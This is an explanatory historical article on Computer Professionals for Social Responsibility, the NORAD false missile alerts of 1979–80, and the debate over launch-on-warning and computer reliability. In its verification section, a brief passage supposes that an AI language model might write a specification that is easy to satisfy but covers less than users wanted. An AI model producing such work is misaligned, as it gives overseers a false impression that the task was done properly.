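# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility on computer error, false missile alerts and launch-on-warning

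## The false missile alerts of 1979–80 and the founding of CPSR

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an American association of computer scientists who argued that nobody could make computers reliable enough for nuclear weapons policy to depend on them. It began in 1981 as a mailing list at a California research laboratory, incorporated in 1983 and dissolved in 2013. Its early members worried most about nuclear war, particularly one started by a faulty computer.

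They had recent grounds for this worry. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian command, ran the missile warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. Four times between November 1979 and June 1980, its computers showed Soviet missiles on American screens when no attack was under way. These were false alerts, meaning warnings of a missile attack when there is none, whatever the cause. Officers caught each one within minutes, but whether they would always have that much time depended on how quickly the United States meant to fire back.

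### How a warning reached the command posts

In June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to find out what had gone wrong. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater 1980), describes the path of a warning. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and radars tracked the missile itself some minutes later. Heat and radar echoes are different physical signals, so a fluke that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor will rarely cause one in the other. The rule that both kinds must show an attack is called dual phenomenology.

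A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect it about halfway through its flight, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the fullest statement of CPSR's case. Submarines could fire from much closer. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report a missile launched from the sea off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A coastal radar had misidentified an old rocket body, which was about to fall out of orbit, as a missile.

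Four command posts received the warnings: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska (which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed the data and passed on the results. So for a submarine attack, SAC could compare two displays, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD.

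If the data looked threatening or just odd, the posts held a conference call. The lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, was a routine call among duty officers, held about four times a day in 1979. The second, the Threat Assessment Conference, brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and started the first steps to protect the forces. The third, the Missile Attack Conference, would have brought in the president, but nobody had convened one by the time Hart and Goldwater reported.

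### Riding out an attack, or launching on warning

A country that rides out an attack retaliates only after it is certain that an attack has taken place. Under that policy a false alert refutes itself, since no warheads arrive. Launch-on-warning means firing retaliatory missiles on sensor evidence, before any attacking warhead has exploded, and so before this last check can operate. (Some authors use "launch under attack" as another name for it; others keep that phrase for a launch that needs stronger confirmation.)

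Launch-on-warning became more attractive as missiles became more accurate. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle within which half the warheads should land. Borning gives 1,300 metres for the old American Titan II and 280 metres for a version of the Minuteman III, and the Soviet figures he cites fell from 1,400 metres to 350. A concrete silo that could survive a warhead landing a kilometre away might not survive one landing 300 metres away. A side that feared for its silos could plan to launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrived, so that they would hit empty silos. An enemy who expected this would have less reason to attack.

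*'Launch On Warning'* (Schaefer, 1981), an article by a Boston activist published the year CPSR began, lists two other ways to protect the missiles. The United States could shoot down the incoming warheads, or it could move a new missile, the MX, among many shelters so that the Soviet Union could not tell where to aim. Both were expensive and hard to build. Schaefer thought the problem was imaginary, because American submarines and bombers would survive a strike on the silos. But she argued that as long as the Pentagon wanted to save its land-based missiles, launch-on-warning would remain an option, one that depended heavily on what NORAD's computers displayed.

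### The alert of 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November those computers displayed a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system. It also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon, where the duty officer convened a Threat Assessment Conference. Ten fighters took off. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

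Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum attached to Odom's memorandum, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed a problem, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. Brown also assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but Schaefer writes that the missile bases went to a low-level alert, in which crews take out their launch keys. Brown was better placed to know, but he also had an interest in defending his department.

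Staff were testing software on NORAD's new computer system, 427M, when the simulated attack crossed "inexplicably" from the test into the regular display, according to the National Security Archive. This corrects press reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and the similar account in Borning's article. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could replicate the precise failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but got no money for it. After the false alert, it got funding for an off-site test facility, and the congressional auditors at GAO put the cost at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

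### Three alerts in ten days

The next fault was in the equipment, so the separate test facility could not prevent it. On 28 May 1980 a SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody acted on it, and outsiders learned of it only decades later, from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum that Brown sent to Carter on 7 June. The public version of the Hart–Goldwater report omits the incident.

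At 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff saw nothing on their own displays. SAC's duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines, as the rules required. SAC had once kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. Brown (1980) explained in *False Missile Alerts* that because the bombers now waited on the ground, SAC had to raise their alert status on any warning, however unlikely.

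The screens cleared and then filled again. Six minutes in, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's display also began to show an attack, and then showed 220 land-based missiles as having all landed already. By then no one believed the displays, because the posts were seeing different numbers that followed no plausible pattern of attack, and no sensor had detected anything.

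Hart and Goldwater write that the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off because the conference had convened, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Accounts of how long the alert lasted differ by a factor of ten. Borning wrote that it ended after 3 minutes 12 seconds, while the Department of Defense chronology has the bomber alert ending 33 minutes after the first false display. The two figures probably measure different things, since Brown wrote that the right people had recognised the indications as false within two to three minutes. The shorter figure fits that moment of recognition but badly understates how long the crews sat in their aircraft.

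NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur, and added a program to catch it. The error recurred on 6 June at 3:38 p.m., and the program failed to stop it. SAC's crews started their engines a second time, and their alert lasted 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House note written that afternoon, says the response stayed below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference, although GAO later counted it as one.

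### The fault, and the chip that would not fail again

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending filler messages in the same form as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles detected. A minicomputer called a multiplexer assembled the messages. When one of its components failed, it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s, at random positions and for random recipients. (Borning says "random digits", but Brown and the senators both specify 2s.) A field of 000 could become 002 or 200, and SAC's display would show two missiles or two hundred.

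In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit. Ordinary error detection is good at catching such a small change. In a cyclic redundancy check, for instance, the sender runs a fixed calculation on the bits of a message and attaches the result. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that the message was corrupted. NORAD's messages carried no such check. NORAD's staff also couldn't see what their equipment was sending, because their own display got its data by another route, so they could truthfully tell SAC that they had no sign of an attack while the equipment was sending warnings of one.

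In response, NORAD changed the filler messages so they no longer resembled warnings, added error checks, and installed a display of its outgoing traffic. SAC's duty officers got new instructions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

Officials blamed a 46-cent integrated circuit, a 74175. On 12 July, however, Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had tested the suspected circuit and could not make it fail again. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence, the National Security Archive reports. Brown's account is consistent with the senators' statement that NORAD reproduced the mistake on 6 June, because the whole system repeated its error that day, while Brown was describing tests of the suspected part.

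Some doubt remains about the chip. Brown's staff had called it the most likely cause but were not certain, and an intermittent fault can disappear during testing whether or not engineers have picked the right component. However, the contractor Ford Aerospace analysed the failures and named the 74175 as the cause, in a finding that Hart and Goldwater print in their appendix. There is hardly any doubt about the multiplexer. All the false data passed through it, and Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, records the same computer configuration in all three incidents. Any part of that machine that flipped the same bit would have had the same result. GAO therefore emphasised the insufficient software checks on outgoing messages and called the June failures preventable.

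Hart and Goldwater wrote that false alerts would happen again and that the country would have to rely on the people at the screens to recognise them. They noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after everyone knew the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that happened to begin with stray data. Brown feared that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a true one.

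### From a mailing list to an association

In 1981 Severo Ornstein and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) set up a mailing list for people concerned about nuclear war, and people from Stanford joined. Ornstein had started his career on military projects, including SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. Finn and DuPont (2020) explain in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, their history of the group, that it was easier to question such work at PARC because its researchers felt little pressure to seek Pentagon funding. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, and early in 1983 CPSR registered as a non-profit organisation and started a newsletter. Brian Cantwell Smith was its first president. Lucy Suchman and John Larson co-directed the Palo Alto chapter, which set the national agenda. An early advertisement warned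 that "computer failure or human error, singly or in combination" could set off a nuclear war by accident. This was close to the official diagnoses of the false alerts, which blamed computer failure in June 1980 and human error in November 1979.

The founders modeled CPSR on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group from the 1960s. The physicians had shown that members of a profession could take a moral position on nuclear war and still speak as experts, and CPSR wanted computer professionals to do the same. CPSR also copied the group's system of local chapters.

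Members disagreed about whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or solely because it would not work, and Suchman often led these discussions. Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, above all arguments about the limits of computing, and in public CPSR largely kept to them. Technical arguments did not require members to share a political ideology, and outsiders had reason to listen to specialists who were putting their own contracts at risk. But opponents could reply that engineers would fix whatever did not work, a reply that would not answer a moral objection. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman tried to address this weakness in a 1984 article on military artificial intelligence. They argued that any computer system may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated, and that because this limit is fundamental, no one should use such systems for decisions with potentially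 devastating consequences.

When the Cold War ended, many of CPSR's founders became less active and money ran short. In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online. CPSR then shifted its main focus from nuclear weapons to privacy and free speech on computer networks.

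## CPSR's case against relying on warning computers

By the time CPSR incorporated, NORAD had changed the equipment and procedures behind the 1979–80 alerts. To argue that NORAD's computers were still unfit to trigger a nuclear response, CPSR had to show that other faults would remain however well the engineers worked. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, made the fullest attempt to show this. His work began with a graduate seminar in autumn 1982. He published an early version of the argument with an international physicians' group in 1984 and expanded it into his 1987 article.

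Borning argued that neither superpower could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume its warning computers will never fail. A failure that helped to start a nuclear war would do more damage than any other computer failure, so a warning system has to meet a higher standard than any other system. He tried to show "considerable doubt" that anyone could make warning systems reliable enough, rather than prove that they would fail, and he thought this doubt was reason enough not to depend on them.

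### Why good engineering leaves faults behind

Computers fail when parts break, engineers design hardware or software badly, programmers make errors in writing or repairing code, or operators make mistakes. In a large system, even tiny risks add up. Edmund Berkeley, who edited the magazine Computers and People (1985), wrote in an editorial that if each of 10,000 steps has a 99.99 per cent chance of going right, all of them will go right only about one time in three.

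Engineers escape this arithmetic through redundancy, installing spares that take over when something fails. But spares make a system more complicated, which can cause new failures. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software, and a fifth running different software as a backup. A repair to an earlier timing fault left a 1-in-67 chance that the computers would be out of step when they started up, and this fault delayed the first launch at the last minute. A shuttle with one computer could not have had it. According to a textbook that Borning cites, a repair has a 20 to 50 per cent chance of introducing a new error.

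Redundancy also depends on the spares failing independently. Suppose two warning systems each give a false alert on one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days, but if one event can disturb both, their false alerts will coincide far more often. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in 1975, a fire in a single cable tray disabled many of the redundant safety systems. Dual phenomenology relies on independence too. Borning accepted that satellites and radars would hardly ever give a false alert together, but only "under normal circumstances".

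Some of the weaknesses Borning found were just bad practice. In a 1977 exercise, only 38 per cent of attempts to use the military's worldwide command computer system succeeded. The general in charge of NORAD's combat operations once picked up the special telephone to the Pentagon to show a visiting writer how it worked, and nothing happened. He had not known to dial 0 for the operator. Borning agreed that better equipment and training could fix much of this, but he thought the hardest errors came earlier, when people decide what a system should do.

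### The moon over Greenland

A specification states in writing what a system should do in each circumstance. If its writers forget a circumstance, the system can work exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing.

On 5 October 1960, NORAD's warning system showed a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland had picked up echoes from the rising moon. No component had broken, but nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act.

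Officers dismissed the warning partly because they knew things the computers did not take into account. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, mentions that the radar was newly installed, that international tension was fairly low, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Accounts of the check differ. Berkeley wrote that NORAD's duty officer telephoned Thule, whose staff soon found the error, while Smith wrote that an attempt to override the problem failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Both men relied on press reports and popular books, so the details are uncertain. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, says that it took 15 to 20 minutes to show that the warning was false. If so, a real missile detected by the radar could have reached the United States by the time the check ended.

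Thompson, writing for a British group called Computing and Social Responsibility, drew a stronger conclusion than Borning did. He argued that nobody can build a reliable automatic launch-on-warning system, "not in five years, not ever", because nobody can list every situation in advance. This goes too far, because an incomplete list makes a system fallible, but an omission that matters once in a million years would be tolerable. Borning needed only the weaker claim that nobody knows how often the omissions will matter.

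### What a correctness proof proves

In the 1980s the Pentagon was spending millions of dollars on program verification, in which a person or a computer proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Smith, CPSR's first president, asked whether people could feel safer if someone had verified the launch-on-warning software. He answered no and used a small example to explain why.

Suppose someone wants a program that splits a number into two factors. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program and proves that it always meets this specification. Then someone enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is sound, because 1 × 14 = 14, but the specification left out a requirement that its writer took for granted. If the writer then rules out the number 1, the program may return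 −1 and −14.

A proof of correctness therefore shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree with each other. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Both descriptions rest on a model, which is a simplified picture of the world. A model for prescribing drugs might include a patient's weight but not their taste in music. Mathematicians had a theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world. The 1960 warning system went wrong because its model did not account for the moon. Writing a formal specification and proving that the program met it would have given the designers no reason to discover this omission. Simulations have the same weakness, because programmers build them from the same kind of model.

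Smith also said that, in practice, verifiers could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, while the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, would need at least ten million. Borning likewise judged that verifying programs as complex as those analysing satellite data in real time was well beyond the state of the art.

AI is now weakening this practical limit. By 2026, language models could write long proofs in formal languages, and a small separate program could check every step, so nobody had to trust the model. Applied to warning software, this could remove many errors made in coding and repair, and make it practical to verify programs that people would never have had time to verify by hand. But the checker still compares a program only with its specification. A model can also suggest circumstances that the engineers left out of the specification,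 which might well include the moon, but no checker can certify that the list is complete. If a model writes both the specification and the program, the factoring mistake could also recur in a new way, because the model may write a specification that is easy to satisfy and covers less than its users wanted, so someone who understands missile warning still has to read it.

### Testing for a crisis

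Most people trust software because it has worked for a long time, not because anyone has proved it correct. Borning thought long use was the right test. Routine operation soon exposes a problem such as the moon setting off a false alarm, and engineers can then correct it. But a warning system must also work during a crisis, when both sides have put their forces on high alert. As far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never been through this at the same time, and nobody could responsibly create such a crisis for practice.

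Borning remarked that showing by testing that an error is rare takes "prohibitively long", but he gave no figures. A simple calculation, which is not his or CPSR's, shows the scale of the problem. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing dangerously in each crisis, and that crises are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* crises without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the largest *p* compatible with a clean record at the 95 per cent confidence level. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After ten crises without a failure, the exact formula shows that the risk could still be as high as 26 per cent per crisis. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crises without a failure.

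The calculation uses only the record of crises. Engineers also have evidence from exercises, component tests and routine operation, so they know more than the rule alone implies. But the rule also assumes that the system stays the same. Each new weapon changes what a warning system has to do, and Borning pointed out that changing systems are more prone to error.

Martin Moore, a software analyst for a military contractor, replied to critics of missile defence that people already rely on systems they cannot fully test. He was writing in Neumann's online digest, *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (1985). Moore had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. If that system failed to act, a rocket could kill thousands of people, and if it acted wrongly, it could blow up a space shuttle. Nobody could test it completely without destroying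 a missile, yet he judged the risk of failure acceptably low.

This is good evidence that a system can earn some trust without a full test, but it is weaker evidence about missile warning. The staff at Cape Canaveral know when a rocket will take off and where it should go, and no enemy is trying to confuse them. Warning officers cannot schedule their opponent's actions, and the opponent's own warning system monitors theirs.

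Borning based his argument about tight coupling on this last point. Two sides are tightly coupled when one side's alert quickly provokes the other's, leaving little time to catch an error. When about 100 American bomber crews started their engines on 3 June 1980, Soviet observers may have noticed. If the Soviet Union had raised its own readiness in response, American officers could have taken this as confirmation of the attack shown on their screens. Pentagon officials said they had seen no such rise. When a reporter asked Thomas Ross, an assistant defense secretary, about the danger of alerts provoking each other, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

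Borning concluded that American and Soviet forces formed a single interacting system. In calm times it had enough human checks to absorb an error, or perhaps a few. In a crisis, officers would be less ready to blame the computer, and unrelated events could look like parts of one plan. He took an example from the political scientist Paul Bracken. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that this might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The jets turned out to be a flock of swans, the aircraft over Syria were escorting the country's president, the bomber had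 mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

The case shows how a crisis can make bad information more believable, whatever its source. A false alert that officers would dismiss in a quiet week might have seemed consistent with the other four reports that night. No computer was at fault, however, so the case does not show that computers are unreliable.

### Extending the case to artificial intelligence

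Other CPSR members made similar arguments before Borning's article appeared. Eight members of the Madison, Wisconsin, chapter prepared *Computer Unreliability and Nuclear War* for a symposium on the medical consequences of nuclear war in October 1983 and completed it in June 1984. They wrote for readers who knew little about computing and covered military uses of computers, the causes of unreliability, and artificial intelligence.

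AI had become urgent because of a new programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for critical defence problems. The programme would spend $600 million over five years and was meant to produce self-driving vehicles, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage battles.

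DARPA proposed to answer the complaint that computers cannot handle the unexpected by building computers that could reason and adapt. It conceded in its plan that computers with "inflexible logic" were of limited value when events were hard to predict, but said battles were becoming too fast and complicated for people to manage without help. It said commanders defending against nuclear missiles would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

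Ornstein, Smith and Suchman assessed this plan in a 1984 article, and Computers and People reprinted a version of it in 1985. They argued that DARPA was hoping for reliable decisions in circumstances where neither computers nor people might be able to make them. People cope with surprises by drawing on an enormous background of common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house does not have to explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. The expert systems of the time, which followed rules that programmers had collected from specialists, had less common sense than a small child. That comparison is now out of date, because present language models can deal with fallen trees and flat tyres. The argument about testing still applies, since even a more capable system needs a record in real crises before anyone can know how it will behave in them.

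Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, responded in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where the assessment had first appeared. CPSR had already quoted against him a remark he made at a 1984 Senate hearing on missile defence. When Senator Joseph Biden raised the possibility that the president might make a mistake, Cooper said, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." The remark was offhand, and DARPA's written plan makes the case better, but it shows the kind of confidence that worried CPSR.

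The computer scientist Mark Stefik published a more favourable assessment in July 1985. According to Finn and DuPont, supporters of the DARPA programme saw a chance to change computer science research for generations, which was what CPSR feared. That chance was a reason to fund the research, but it did not address the argument about reliability. DARPA could produce excellent science without producing anything fit for nuclear command. The CPSR authors said they did not object to the underlying technology.

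### Whether the remedy must be political

Borning concluded that nuclear war is a political problem whose solutions people must seek in the "political, human realm". Ornstein, Smith and Suchman reached much the same conclusion. But the claim that computers will sometimes fail is far from enough to establish it.

Borning never estimated the probability of an accidental war. He granted that a war caused by an isolated computer or operator error was "probably not a primary risk", and that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in 1979 and 1980. He feared a combination of an international crisis, alerts that reinforced each other, and some error. Testing and coupling are therefore the most important parts of his case. Broken chips and faulty repairs show that errors will keep happening, but they don't show that those errors will lead to war.

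Without a probability, the argument depends largely on who bears the burden of proof, and Borning put it on those who would rely on the computers. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, objected to this kind of argument in Neumann's digest, although he was discussing computer risks in general and missile defence in particular. He said that no accepted principle of computer science showed that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. David Parnas, a leading critic of missile defence software, replied that he claimed only that nobody could know the program was right. Peter Karp defended CPSR on similar grounds, arguing that when a question can't be settled by theory, the public has to rely on professional judgment, and that people who have debugged large systems are among the best placed to give it.

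McCarthy's other objection, that critics listed the risks of using computers but ignored the risks of not using them, is a stronger one against Borning's case. Placing the burden of proof on one side is reasonable if the alternative is safe. But advocates of launch-on-warning believe that missiles left in their silos may tempt an enemy to strike first. If that is true, both policies carry an unknown risk of nuclear war, and the size of the disaster counts against both.

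Technical improvements can be worthwhile even if they cannot be perfect. An ordinary error check on NORAD's messages would probably have prevented the alerts of June 1980. Ashton Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, took seriously the idea that an "ineradicable residue of uncertainty" would always remain, but complained that few people offered constructive advice on reducing the risks. Borning did not oppose such work, and he praised the coded locks that prevented crews from arming most American nuclear weapons without authority from above.

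His conclusion is more convincing if "political" means changing how much damage an error can do. Even if engineers make false alerts rarer, only governments can decide how quickly they will act on one. Smith suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. He thought people should worry about a human deciding in seconds for much the same reasons as they would about a computer, because both would be reasoning from a partial model of the situation. Borning described a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former launch control officer, that the United States wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating, which would leave a day to discover that an alert was false.

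Even Blair's policy would need engineering that nobody could fully test. Enough of the command system would have to survive the first day of a nuclear war to send an order, and Borning himself doubted that anyone could be sure it would. But if the system failed under Blair's policy, a real attack might go unanswered, whereas an error under launch-on-warning could start a war when there had been no attack.

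## The case for a launch-on-warning option, and the evidence on accidental war

Blair's 24-hour wait would have removed a threat that American commanders considered useful. Borning reports that General Richard Ellis of SAC testified to Congress that the United States must keep launch-on-warning as an option because "the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used". A Soviet planner therefore had to allow for the chance of hitting empty silos. If Ellis was right, the option deters an attack even if no president ever uses it.

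### An option the enemy has to plan for

Harold Brown had made the same argument in 1970, nine years before he had to explain a false alert to President Carter. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he thought launch-on-warning could make an attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. As defense secretary, he supported putting a launch-under-attack option, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not distinguish from launch-on-warning, in the nuclear war plan. President Reagan kept the option, but his directive on nuclear planning said the United States would not rely on launch-on-warning in an "irrevocable manner". It also said the United States had to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty as to how we might actually respond."

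The option was also cheap. The Congressional Research Service (1981) gave Congress nine proposals for dealing with the missiles' vulnerability, including small submarines and moving the MX among many shelters. The Pentagon's version of the shelter plan would have used 200 missiles, 5,000 shelters and 8,000 miles of special roads, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*. Nevada and Utah refused to host it, and the Pentagon eventually put 50 MX missiles in old Minuteman silos. When senators asked in 1983 why the new missiles would be any safer there, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey replied that they would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack", but neither would say whether the United States intended to do so.

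A president could keep the capability, let Soviet planners worry about it, and privately resolve never to use it. This is the defenders' best answer to CPSR, because a launch option that nobody uses cannot turn a false alert into a war. But keeping the capability means keeping procedures and crews trained for a quick launch. Blair recalled practising launch-on-warning "a hundred times" as a launch officer between 1972 and 1974. He later testified that American forces were "operationally geared" for it, because their commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and still retaliate. He called the warning system "fairly fault tolerant", but not enough to justify relying on launch-on-warning. If Blair was right, a president who wanted to wait would have had only minutes to depart from the plan the forces knew best.

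A 1975 RAND report estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. The northern radars could confirm an attack only about halfway through a 30-minute flight, which would leave roughly eight minutes to assess the radar data, reach the president and get a decision. A president who acted on satellite data alone might have had twice as long. Requiring both satellite and radar confirmation, known as dual phenomenology, therefore uses up much of the time that launch-on-warning needs, which gives advocates of launch-on-warning a reason to drop the requirement.

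Odom, who had taken the telephone call about the rocket body off Oregon, wanted to cancel the option. In the autumn of 1979 he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that the missiles were under attack. He also thought a launch would achieve little, because it would hit "empty Soviet silos", and its explosions could destroy American missiles that arrived later. Another critique from within the Carter administration conceded that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but objected to a policy that required it.

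Odom's point about the silos weakens the claim that the missiles had to leave quickly to catch Soviet missiles on the ground, but it does not refute Ellis, since a launch could threaten airfields and command centres instead. Even the physicist Richard Garwin, who favoured a form of the option, thought it impossible to catch the Soviet missiles on the ground. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), he said that after striking first, the Soviet Union would have its remaining weapons ready to launch under attack.

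### Garwin's fifty missiles

Garwin, a defence consultant, proposed a launch-under-attack system that he thought could be made safe. The United States would switch it on only if its submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites showed a massive attack, the president or a successor would judge whether the attack was real, and everything else would follow a plan fixed in advance. About 50 Minuteman III missiles would launch unarmed, and a coded command could arm them in flight. If the warning was false, the missiles would not explode, and the United States would still have most of its land-based force.

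With this safeguard, a president could launch on warning but wait to see whether Soviet warheads exploded before sending the command to arm, because an American missile launched 15 minutes after the Soviet ones would also arrive about 15 minutes after them. That would restore the last check that launch-on-warning normally gives up, provided the command system could still send the code after those explosions.

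Garwin also estimated the risk that random electrical noise would fire the missiles, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. He assumed that the receivers would pick up 1,000 random signals a minute, though he expected less than one a year, and that one 20-digit code would be enough to fire, though his design required two. At that rate, the receivers would get about 5.3 × 10⁸ signals a year. With 10²⁰ possible codes, the yearly chance that one of the signals matches is about 5 × 10⁻¹², or five in a trillion. Garwin expressed the risk as less than a tenth of a second off the average human life.

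Borning accepted the calculation "in a narrow sense" but called it most misleading, because it ignored "the host of other things that might go wrong." A correct code sent in response to a false alert would still launch the missiles. Garwin mentioned false sensor readings as a reason to launch the missiles unarmed, but his figure of five in a trillion includes neither those readings nor faults inside the missile. On 10 January 1984, according to War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a guidance computer fault, not a random code, produced a message that a Minuteman III was starting its own launch sequence. Security forces parked a truck on the silo lid. The officer in charge later denied that there had been any real danger of a launch.

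Borning also objected that Garwin would abandon dual phenomenology, the requirement that two different kinds of sensor confirm an attack. Several infrared satellites can protect against a fault in one of them, but the same natural event might trigger false alerts from them all. His last objection, and the hardest to meet, was that Soviet radars would detect 50 incoming missiles but could not show that they were unarmed. If the Soviet Union then launched on warning, war would begin even though Garwin's safeguard had kept the American warheads from exploding.

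### Whether people would catch the error

All of this would matter much less if the people at the screens could be trusted to recognise a false alert in time. The American record on this is encouraging. Officers dismissed every false alert of 1979–80 within minutes. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because the human part of the system had corrected the electronic part.

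The senators also counted how often the warning centres had to make such judgments. From January 1979 to June 1980 the centres held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences. None of these concerned a threatening or ambiguous launch, though critics sometimes cited the figure as a count of false alerts. Many arose because satellites sensitive enough to catch every missile also pick up other sources of heat. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Only four cases reached a Threat Assessment Conference. Computers were responsible for two of these, in November 1979 and June 1980. The other two arose from the rocket body in October 1979 and a Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980, in which a submarine missile fired from near the Kuril Islands appeared to be on an unusual course.

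Such a record shows that the officers had a lot of practice at dismissing harmless signals, but they got it in peacetime, when nearly every warning was bound to be false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and that the system always detects a real attack and also gives one serious false alert a year. Then only about one alert in 1,000 is real, and an officer who dismisses them all will almost always be right.

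Suppose that in one week of a severe crisis the chance of an attack is 5 per cent and the chance of a false alert is 2 per cent, about the same rate as before. If an alert comes, the probability that it is real is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.02), or about 71 per cent. The officer's habit of dismissing alerts, which worked well in calm times, would now be wrong more often than right. Believing the alert would still be a mistake 29 per cent of the time.

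A 71 per cent chance that an attack is real does not by itself mean that a president should launch. Launching would save some missiles if the attack were real, but it would not stop the incoming warheads, and it would start a nuclear war if the alert were false. A second, independent kind of sensor would help much more than a faster decision. If radar showed 99 of every 100 false satellite alerts to be false and confirmed every real attack, an alert that passed both checks in that week would be real more than 99 per cent of the time.

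Borning could not find out whether the Soviet warning system had produced similar false alerts, but it had. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computers at a Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as false. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Investigators blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as the heat of rocket motors. The incident became public only in the 1990s.

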